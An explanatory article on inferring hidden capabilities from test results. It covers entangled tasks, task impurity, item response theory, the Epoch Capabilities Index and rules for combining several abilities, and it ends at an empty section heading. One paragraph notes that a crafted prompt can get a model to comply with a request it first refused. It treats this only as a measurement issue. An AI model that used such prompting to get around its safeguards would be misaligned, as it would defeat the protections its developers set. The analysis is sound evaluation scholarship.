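# Inferring hidden capabilities from performance on tasks that need several abilities at once

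## Why a capability cannot be read off a test result

A capability, such as navigation, memory or language comprehension, is a lasting property of a person, animal or computer program that lets it succeed at tasks up to some level of difficulty. Researchers cannot observe capabilities directly. They have to infer each one from successes and failures on tasks, almost all of which draw on several capabilities at once. Psychologists built most of the tools for this inference for human test-takers. People who study animals and AI systems have borrowed some of those tools and added their own.

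*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a task from Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena in which a software agent has to find a reward. In this task, the reward disappears behind one of three walls. To get it, the agent needs object permanence, the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight. It also has to remember which wall the reward went behind, and to navigate over ramps and around the wall. If the agent never reaches the reward, it may not understand that the reward still exists, it may have forgotten which wall to go to, or it may have got stuck on a ramp. That makes three possible explanations if exactly one ability was missing, and seven if any combination could be. The failure alone does not show which is correct. If the same agent does well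 on other tasks with difficult routes, and on others that demand a lot of memory, then a lack of object permanence becomes the likely explanation.

Arithmetic word problems have the same structure. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, use this one: Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, so how much does she earn? The solver has to read the text, choose the operations that turn it into 12 × (50/60), and calculate 10. A wrong number at the end could come from any of these steps. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested fairly small language models on parts of the problem, asking in one condition only for the expression and in another only for the value of a ready-made expression. When the models had to answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps, they made more errors in calculating than in setting up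 the expression. Letting four of the models write out their steps raised accuracy on the full problems by about 63 percentage points on average. Pure calculation improved by 59 points, and setting up the expression in symbols by only 7. Anyone who had taken the low scores on the full problems as a sign of poor reasoning would mostly have blamed the wrong ability. (The models were not especially good at setting up expressions either. One of them managed it 46 percent of the time.)

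Even the expression-only condition tests two abilities together, because the model must read the story and then choose the operations. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015), in *Word problems*, review evidence that many pupils who calculate well and read well still fail word problems, which suggests that connecting the text to the arithmetic is a separate step. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* reports that the difficulty of the language and that of the arithmetic interact in adults, so a tester cannot simply subtract the effect of difficult wording from a score.

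### Terms, and the trouble with average scores

An *item* is one question or task instance that a tester can score. *Performance* is the observed result of one system on one item or set of items. The *demand* of an item is how much of a given capability it requires. For example, remembering five objects has a higher memory demand than remembering two. A system has a level for each capability and tends to succeed when the demand is below that level. *Ability* means the same as capability and is the more usual word when the level is expressed as a number. A system's *ability profile* is a list of its levels on several abilities. An *entangled task* is one whose result depends on more than one capability, so a failure does not show which one was missing. The hidden reward and Weng's wages are entangled tasks.

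A *construct* is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as object permanence, and its definition comes from a theory rather than from the test. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that the analyst infers from recorded data. Labelling a latent variable "memory" does not show that it corresponds to memory. Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova, in a research proposal on the funding platform Manifund, treat the capabilities of language models as latent variables. They point out that a language model that lacks a capability will do badly on every question that requires it, while one that has the capability will do better on those questions but may still fail some because it lacks something else.

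An average score depends on the items in the test as well as on the system's capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 95 percent of items with two hiding places to remember and on 10 percent of items with six. It scores 78 percent on a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but 27 percent on a test with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones. A benchmark result is therefore a poor guide to performance on a different set of items. Agents with equal scores can also have different capabilities. If two agents each solve half of a test, but one fails because it keeps getting lost and the other because it keeps forgetting, they will perform very differently on a task that needs only memory.

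### Failing with the capability and succeeding without it

A system can fail a test item even though it has the capability being tested, and it can pass without having it, so a tester who infers capabilities directly from results can be wrong. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in a paper first circulated as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), illustrate both cases with students. One student knows the material but fails the exam because of anxiety, while another does not know it but passes by cheating.

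A model that has a capability can still fail a task that tests it, most obviously because it lacks another ability the task needs, as with the models that could set up a problem but not finish it. Unclear instructions can also make it fail. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, accidental instability in the generated text and errors in extracting the answer as reasons why a language model may miss a single item. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that cannot reply in the test's format may still show this understanding in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations of the story. When studies compare people with models, the people often get instructions and practice trials that the models do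 not. For this reason, Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should equalise such superficial constraints before they treat a difference in behaviour as a difference in underlying capacity.

A model can also fail a test item because it does not attempt it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal looks like a failure on the item. But Harding and Sharadin note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a suitably crafted prompt can get the same model to comply. It seems more plausible that the model already had the capability and the first prompt did not bring it out than that the new prompt created it.

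An agent that lacks a capability can pass a test of it only through luck, memorised answers or a shortcut. With three walls, an agent that navigates well but picks a wall at random will find the reward a third of the time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who reliably tells genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen all of these vases before and remember their labels. Or he may be sorting the vases by condition, which works because the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his perfect record is no evidence that he could detect a forgery elsewhere.

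A language model can do well on a test by memorising the answers or by using rules of thumb that happen to work. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test its causal reasoning. BERT, an earlier model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using a few rules of thumb. One was to accept any conclusion whose words all occur in the premise. That rule wrongly accepts "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When researchers wrote examples on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

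Children take shortcuts as well. In an experiment that Daroczy and colleagues describe, 97 first and second graders were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and were asked the captain's age. Of these, 76 calculated an answer from the two numbers. This habit is reasonable in a classroom, because textbook problems generally have a solution and use every number in the text, and they contain stock phrases that indicate the operation. A child who combines the numbers as the phrases suggest will get many textbook problems right, so we cannot tell from the score whether the child understood the story.

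Millière and Rathkopf observe that experimental psychologists who study humans are wary of inferring either competence from success or incompetence from failure, whereas people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first error.

### Competence, performance and impure tasks

Millière and Rathkopf take the word "competence" from linguistics. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. People often make false starts, break rules and change plans mid-sentence when they speak, but this does not mean that they do not know their own grammar. Memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention also affect what they say, so competence is only one of several factors behind any utterance. Both linguists and children learning the language have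 to work out the underlying rules from this imperfect record.

The distinction also applies to testing, with one change. Chomsky could set memory limits aside as irrelevant to grammar, but in the hidden-reward task memory is one of the abilities at issue. Which ability is the target and which is a disturbance depends on what the tester wants to know, so the same item can be used to test memory, with navigation as the disturbance, or the other way around.

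Psychologists who study executive functions call this the *task impurity problem*. Executive functions are the control processes with which people switch between tasks, update what they are holding in mind and suppress habitual responses. They work by regulating other processes, such as vision or speech, so any test of an executive function also tests some of those other processes. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) points out that a low score on a single executive test therefore does not necessarily mean impaired executive functioning. Its example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people discover a sorting rule from feedback and have to adapt when the rule changes. Different researchers had described it as a measure of set shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving and categorisation, but nobody had independently tested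 any of these suggestions.

Two abilities can each affect performance on tests of the other. Diamond (2020), in *Executive functions*, warns that a child might fail a working-memory task because of poor inhibitory control, or an inhibitory-control task because of poor working memory. According to *Unity or Diversity in Executive Functions*, as of 2025 no task yet assessed one executive function in isolation.

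Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, break the variation in people's scores on an executive test into four sources. In symbols, a score is roughly

$$S = A + B + C + E$$

where *A* comes from the specific function that the test targets, *B* from a general control ability that all executive tasks share, *C* from abilities that have nothing to do with executive control, and *E* is random error. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, *C* includes colour perception and speed of articulation. In a spatial *n*-back task, where people say whether a location matches the one they saw *n* steps earlier, a poor score could come from weak updating (*A*), weak general control (*B*) or weak spatial processing (*C*).

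The part of a score that reflects other abilities can be very large. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* reports an attempt to extract a single inhibition ability from several tasks, which left 77 to 95 percent of the variance unexplained. A likely reason is that the tasks were impure, meaning they also drew on other abilities. The study also considers that inhibition may not be a single process, in which case there was no single ability to extract. Low correlations among the tasks fit both explanations, so a failure to find a construct should not automatically be blamed on impure tasks.

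### Why more items of the same kind do not help

The natural response to a doubtful result is to collect more results, and for some purposes this works. The Manifund proposal puts the uncertainty on a score of 80 percent at about 8 percentage points either way for a test of 100 questions, and about 1 point for a test of 10,000. Lucky guesses and careless slips average out. But consider the average of *n* scores that one person gets on items of the same kind:

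$$\bar{S} = A + B + C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i$$

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. The other three stay the same because every item draws on them in the same way. A longer test therefore estimates the mixture more precisely but does not separate its components.

In the three-wall task, one agent might understand that the reward still exists but be unable to remember where it went. A second might have an excellent memory but wander behind a wall because it does not understand that the reward still exists. If both choose their wall at random and navigate equally well, both succeed on about a third of the trials, and ten thousand trials will distinguish them no better than ten. A perfect record is also ambiguous, because an agent with object permanence can achieve one, and so can an agent that simply runs to the last place where the reward was visible. Statisticians call a quantity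 *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data, so that the data could in principle determine it. Object permanence is not identifiable from these trials alone.

With people, repeating a test may even make it less valid. Miyake and colleagues note that executive control matters most while a task is new, so someone who has done the task many times may no longer need the function the tester wants to measure.

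Snyder and colleagues recommend several tasks that share the target ability and little else, because averaging can remove an unwanted influence only if the tasks don't all share it. If three updating tasks all use spatial displays, their average will still partly reflect spatial ability. A tester can also add control tasks, which remove one requirement and keep the rest. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, takes a related approach. It measures success on a task when the model receives correct results for the preliminary steps, no results, or false ones.

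Even on well-chosen items, more than one internal process can produce the same results. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as a general principle about performance and competence. New items can rule out a particular rival explanation, as the specially written sentences did for BERT's rules of thumb, but only if someone thought to test for it. If two capabilities would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, no behavioural test can tell them apart. Harding and Sharadin suspect that "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. They add that the problem is worse for machine-learning models than for people, because testers know less about how the models work and cannot make the same background assumptions. Examining a model's internal computations may then be the only way to make progress.

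### What it is to have a capability

Philosophers have no agreed analysis of "capability", even for humans. One option is to define it by behaviour alone. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present in a model when average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives minor changes of wording. By that standard Kevin can detect forgeries, as long as the questions are about vases he has memorised. Harding and Sharadin add a condition. On their account a model is able to do something if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and it tries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. As a practical check, they propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does.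 A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but presumably it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its success is no evidence that it can add. The account handles both errors in the same way, by counting refusals and memorised answers as non-attempts. It also allows some shortcuts, so Kevin would count as able to detect forgeries if his rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase. The account is difficult to apply because, as Harding and Sharadin accept, behavioural evidence never fully settles which explanation of an output is best.

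Measurement can go ahead without settling the philosophy, provided that the tester keeps the sources of a result apart. Besides abilities and demands, Burden and colleagues allow for biases, such as a preference for turning left, and for noise. The inference problem is then

$$\text{results} = f(\text{abilities},\ \text{demands},\ \text{other influences})$$

where the tester observes only the results and, sometimes, the demands.

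## Estimating one ability from right and wrong answers

Item response theory specifies the form of *f*. In the simplest case, every answer depends on a single ability, and psychometricians call an item's demand on that ability its *difficulty*. Georg Rasch in Denmark and Frederic Lord in the United States did much of the early work in the 1950s and 1960s, and large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination now use it. The theory places test-takers and items on one scale, so examiners can compare people who answered different questions.

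Rasch's model is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. If they are equal, the test-taker has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units above, and 27 percent at one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, about 2.7, and it does so on every item, easy or hard.

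Items can differ in more than difficulty, so the three-parameter model adds two numbers for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Without guessing, a test-taker whose ability rises from one unit below a question's difficulty to one unit above it goes from a 12 to an 88 percent chance of success if *a* is 2, but from 38 to 62 percent if *a* is 0.5. The *guessing parameter*, *c*, is the chance of success for someone with almost none of the ability, which is about 0.25 for a question with four equally tempting options. With guessing, the difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between *c* and 1. Setting *c* to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and setting every *a* to 1 as well gives Rasch's model.

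### Two test-takers with the same score

Suppose a test has three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Ana passes the easy and medium items and fails the hard one. Ben fails the easy one and passes the other two. Both score two out of three. The table shows the ability that makes each person's answers most probable under each of four assumptions about the items.

| Assumption about the items | Ana | Ben |
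|---|---|---|
| Rasch: equal discrimination, no guessing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination 0.5 (easy), 1 (medium), 2 (hard) | 0.50 | 1.91 |
| Discrimination 2 (easy), 1 (medium), 0.5 (hard) | 1.18 | −0.92 |
| Equal discrimination, guessing parameter 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.52 |

Under the Rasch model, Ana and Ben get the same estimate. Ben's pattern is about seven times less probable than Ana's, but that ratio is the same at every level of ability, so which items they passed adds nothing to what the total score shows about their ability. Statisticians call the total a *sufficient statistic*.

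When items differ in discrimination, the total score is no longer enough to estimate ability, because each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. In the second row, the weights of Ana's passes sum to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and Ben's to 1 + 2 = 3, so Ben's estimated ability is well above Ana's. If the easy item discriminates sharply instead, Ana's estimate is higher. Allowing for guessing also raises Ana's estimate relative to Ben's, because Ben could plausibly have passed the hard item by luck.

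So the same six answers can put Ben above, below or level with Ana, and psychometricians disagree about what to do when items seem to discriminate unequally. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* distinguishes a prescriptive school, which follows Rasch, from a descriptive one. Descriptive analysts add parameters until the model fits the answers. Rasch's followers treat the misfit as a fault in the test and look for its cause, because they think unequal discriminations undermine the idea of difficulty. In the second row, for example, anyone with an ability above 1.67 is more likely to pass the "hard" item than the "easy" one, so the items have no single order of difficulty. A drawback of Rasch's approach is that it may require throwing out informative items. Under either approach, Ben's answers are worth examining further, because carelessness, luck or a second ability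 could have produced them.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The example assumed the difficulties were known, but usually the analyst has only a table of results, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter on AI benchmarks, calls this table the response matrix. Any set of guesses about the abilities and difficulties implies a probability for each right or wrong answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole table, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make it as large as possible. It can start with rough difficulties, find the abilities that fit them best, then find the difficulties that best fit those abilities, repeating both steps until the estimates settle. Testing organisations more often assume that abilities follow a bell curve, use that assumption to estimate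 the item difficulties, and then score individuals.

Test-takers don't all have to answer the same items, but the groups must share some items, or some people must answer items from both sets. If one group answers only the first half of the items and another only the second half, strong people facing hard items would produce the same results as weak people facing easy ones. The reason answers are missing also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that older models on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench faced 713 or 880 problems and newer ones 1,055, so the pattern of missing answers helps indicate which models are likely to be stronger. When someone gets every item right, raising the ability estimate always makes that result more probable, so the best estimate is infinite unless the analyst adds a prior assumption about plausible abilities.

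Even a complete table does not determine where the scale's zero is. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged, because (θ + 5) − (*b* + 5) = θ − *b*. When discriminations can vary, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations also leaves every probability unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore not identifiable, and the analyst has to choose them, for instance by giving the test-takers an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the zero is arbitrary, an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

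### Why items near a test-taker's level tell most

If a strong student passes a very easy item, nobody learns much, because nearly everyone expected it. In the two-parameter model, the *information* an item gives about ability is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the test-taker's chance of success. It is greatest at *P* = 0.5, where ability equals difficulty, and it shrinks towards zero as success becomes either certain or hopeless. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. On 100 Rasch items that a test-taker has an even chance of passing, the standard error is 0.2 units. It rises to 0.46 if the chance is 95 percent, and to about 1 if it is 99 percent. Adaptive tests make use of this by choosing each new item to be close to the current estimate.

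Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that GPT-4.1 scored 87.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91 percent and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5 percent on MATH 500, a benchmark of mathematics problems. On one of the paper's own tasks, which requires a formal proof, the models scored 35, 94 and 49 percent respectively. Part of the difference may be that the two tests require different abilities. But MATH 500 could hardly have separated Gemini and DeepSeek in any case, because both scored close to its maximum.

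A test's designer has to choose which ability levels to measure most precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Spreading out the difficulties widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the estimates noisier.

### One ability, and otherwise unrelated answers

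These calculations rest on two assumptions besides the shape of the curve. *Unidimensionality* means that only one ability separates the test-takers. *Local independence* means that once this ability is fixed, success on one item has no bearing on success on another:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \theta) = P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta)$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results on two items. In a mixed group, answers will still be related. Suppose half the group has a 90 percent chance on each of two items and the other half has a 10 percent chance. Then 41 percent of the whole group will pass both, not the 25 percent that unrelated answers would produce. Local independence requires this relationship to disappear among people of equal ability.

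Five questions about the same reading passage are likely to break this rule, because someone who misunderstands the passage may miss all five. The model then counts one misunderstanding as five separate pieces of evidence. If the five questions are effectively copies of one another, the analyst overstates their information fivefold and reports a standard error less than half the correct size.

A second ability also breaks local independence. Take an agent with a navigation level of 2 and a memory level of −1, and a test in which some items need only navigation and the others need only memory, all with a difficulty of 0. The agent passes 88 percent of the navigation items and 27 percent of the memory items. If the analyst fits a Rasch model with one ability, the estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

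$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} = w\,P_{\text{navigation}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{memory}}$$

where *w* is the share of navigation items. With 80 percent navigation items the estimate is 1.14, and with 20 percent it is −0.44. A second agent with the two levels swapped gets −0.44 on the first test and 1.14 on the second, so the choice of items determines which agent looks more able. Something similar happens when each item needs both abilities and strength in one can offset weakness in the other. Near the items' level of difficulty, the estimate is then roughly

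$$\theta \approx \bar{u}N + \bar{v}M$$

where *N* and *M* are the navigation and memory levels, and *ū* and *v̄* are the average weights that the items give them. The single estimate is a weighted mixture, and whoever picked the items set the weights.

Allowing discriminations to vary does not solve this. If most items depend on navigation, the fitted ability will be close to navigation, the memory items will appear to discriminate poorly, and the model will give them even less weight. If good navigators in the data also tend to have good memories, one number will predict most results well, so an analyst may not notice the mixture. Models with several abilities can represent navigation and memory separately, but they need more informative data.

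### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies the one-ability model to AI systems in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, designed the method to deal with the short life of benchmarks. Within months or a few years of a benchmark's release, the best models get nearly everything right, so a single benchmark rarely covers both old and new models well. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and fitted

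$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because models that took several benchmarks are what links the scale together.

This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of an item. The slope now partly reflects how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would roughly double its weight without adding evidence, which is the reading-passage problem on a larger scale.

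Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

The public index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, which serves the same purpose as the guessing parameter, and adjusts for known faulty questions. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change Epoch made to the statistical method in 2026. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model,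 so it can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. It puts the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent.

Epoch uses the index to compare models that never took the same tests and to track the pace of progress. In the original data, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. Companies can also build their own versions of the index. The online profile *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic runs one with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable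 with the public ones because too few results link the two datasets.

### How far the index's scale can move

Epoch estimates all the values together, so a new model or benchmark can change the score of a model whose own results have stayed the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight and the scale itself as arbitrary. Epoch currently fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, asked how Epoch would re-base the index over time and was told that the rough plan was to keep these two anchors as new benchmarks came in.

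Fixing the scores of two anchor models sets the scale's zero and unit, but other models' scores can still change. Suppose new results widened the underlying gap between the anchors by 5 percent, while the underlying distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model with a score of 174 stayed the same. That model's published score would fall to 130 + 44/1.05, or about 172. So far, changes in scores seem to be about this size or smaller. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change to the Bayesian method shifted scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is small compared with the 20 points between the anchors, although it could matter when comparing two models with nearly equal scores.

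Technical choices can also change the scores. The distribution in the Bayesian version cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The choice could matter because 99.9 percent is 6.9 in log-odds, the units of the S-shaped curve, while 99 percent is 4.6.

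*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that the distances between scores come from the assumed curve. Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The logistic formula counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 percent as two (at a slope of 1), but other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. The essay says this affects details more than the broad trend. It presents a bigger problem, which is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, the index might still rise steadily. The fitted equation can distinguish slower progress from narrower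 benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

This objection seems right about what the data alone can establish. It applies most to claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and much less to rankings. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would be a useful check.

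The index also assumes a single ability. In support of this assumption, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Ho and colleagues found that their equation accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A different selection of benchmarks therefore ranks the models differently, and Epoch shows this by calculating separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 160.

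A single scale is much harder to defend when the data include people. Most people do almost perfectly on the puzzles of ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that no single ordering of difficulty fits both groups. When the lab refitted the data with four abilities instead of one, it predicted left-out scores much better. However, it had results for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs at first gave different answers about what the four abilities were. The answers became consistent only after the lab added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability and that new releases in a model family tend to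 improve on earlier ones.

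## How several abilities combine in a single task

A model with several abilities, such as the policy lab's model with four, needs a rule for combining them when one item draws on more than one. The family of such models is called *multidimensional item response theory*. For two abilities with levels *x*₁ and *x*₂, the *compensatory* rule is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 - b)$$

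where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is the S-shaped curve of the single-ability model, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights of the two abilities on this item, and *b* is its difficulty. The rule adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. The *conjunctive* rule is for items that need both:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(x_1 - b_1) \times \text{logistic}(x_2 - b_2)$$

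Here each ability meets a demand of its own, and the chance of success is the chance of coping with both.

Suppose a specialist has a navigation level of 3 and an object-permanence level of −3, while an all-rounder has 0 for both. If every *a* is 1 and every *b* is 0, both have a 50 percent chance of success under the compensatory rule, because each pair of levels adds up to zero. Under the conjunctive rule, the specialist's chance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5 percent, and the all-rounder's is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Raising the specialist's navigation level from 3 to 6 would increase its chance to 95 percent under the compensatory rule. Its chance would stay at about 5 percent under the conjunctive rule, because the chance of passing the whole task can't exceed the chance of passing the object-permanence part.

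The right rule depends on the task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who forget to do things later and make up for it by planning carefully. But someone with excellent spatial reasoning still cannot drive without having learned the movements. In the hidden-reward task, an agent with plenty of time can look behind all three walls, so good navigation partly makes up for a lack of object permanence, but with a short time limit the agent needs both abilities.

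### Rules in between

Prunty and colleagues treat the two cases as ends of a scale. For each ability they take the margin *m*, which is the agent's level minus the item's demand, and combine the margins with a "soft minimum". For two abilities, leaving out a constant, this is

$$z = -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{-\tau m_1}+e^{-\tau m_2}}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(z)$$

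When τ is close to 0, *z* is the plain average of the margins, so a strength fully offsets a weakness. As τ grows, *z* approaches the smaller margin, so the weaker ability determines the result. The table applies the rule to the specialist and the all-rounder.

| Rule | Specialist (3, −3) | All-rounder (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (τ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
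| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Weakest ability only (τ infinite) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Product (conjunctive rule) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The last two rows differ for the all-rounder because each additional requirement lowers the product. When a task needs ten abilities and each is exactly at the level demanded, the weakest-ability rule still gives 50 percent, while the product gives 0.1 percent.

*Generalised means* do the same job for abilities measured in positive numbers. With equal weights the formula is

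$$M_p = \left(\frac{\theta_1^{\,p}+\theta_2^{\,p}}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

For levels of 1 and 9, the result is 5 when *p* is 1 (the ordinary average), 3 as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 1.8 when *p* is −1. It approaches 1, the lower level, as *p* falls further. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean to score how well an AI system suits a workplace activity, and the soft minimum to explain its test results.

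Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 for the soft minimum after simulating 20 artificial agents with known levels of eight abilities. Under plain averaging, the three abilities that almost every item needed were hard to estimate, with correlations between true and estimated levels of 0.61 to 0.73. With τ at 1, these correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.92, although the correlation for another ability, instrumental reasoning, fell from 0.89 to 0.76. But each simulation used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, so the results show only which rule would make abilities easy to recover if it were true. Prunty and colleagues leave the question of whether real tasks follow that rule to future work.

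### One score, two explanations

Suppose a task follows the conjunctive rule. One agent handles the navigation part 90 percent of the time and the object-permanence part 50 percent of the time, and another agent has these two rates reversed. Both find the reward in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of trials, and so does an agent with a 67 percent chance on each part.

A task that needs only navigation, such as reaching a visible reward over the same ramps, distinguishes the two agents. The first reaches the reward 90 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. The tester can then calculate each agent's chance of success on the object permanence part, which is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 for the first agent and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for the second. With 100 trials of each task, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.06 for the first agent and 0.13 for the second, since dividing by a smaller number magnifies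 the errors. If an agent never manages the navigation, the calculation gives 0/0, and its object permanence stays unknown.

Dividing the success rates is valid only if the conjunctive rule holds. Under the compensatory rule, with weights of 1 and difficulties of 0, the odds multiply instead of the chances. A 90 percent success rate means odds of 9, and a 45 percent rate means odds of 0.82. The odds for object permanence alone are then 0.82/9, or 0.09, which is a chance of 8 percent, compared with 50 percent under the conjunctive rule.

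It also fails if the abilities interfere with each other. For example, keeping the hidden reward in mind might take attention away from the route and lower the first agent's navigation from 90 to 70 percent. Its score on the combined task would then be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent, and dividing by 0.9 would give 39 percent for object permanence, when the true figure is 50.

A milder problem is that good and bad trials for the two abilities may coincide. If each ability works as well in combination as it does alone, the tester can still put limits on the answer. An agent that scores 45 percent on the combined task, and whose navigation fails in 10 percent of trials, must have coped with the object-permanence part in at least 45 percent of trials and at most 55 percent. If an agent does clearly better on the combined task than on navigation alone, its estimated "chance" of coping with the object-permanence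 part would be above 1, which shows that something is wrong.

### Skills that a person has or lacks

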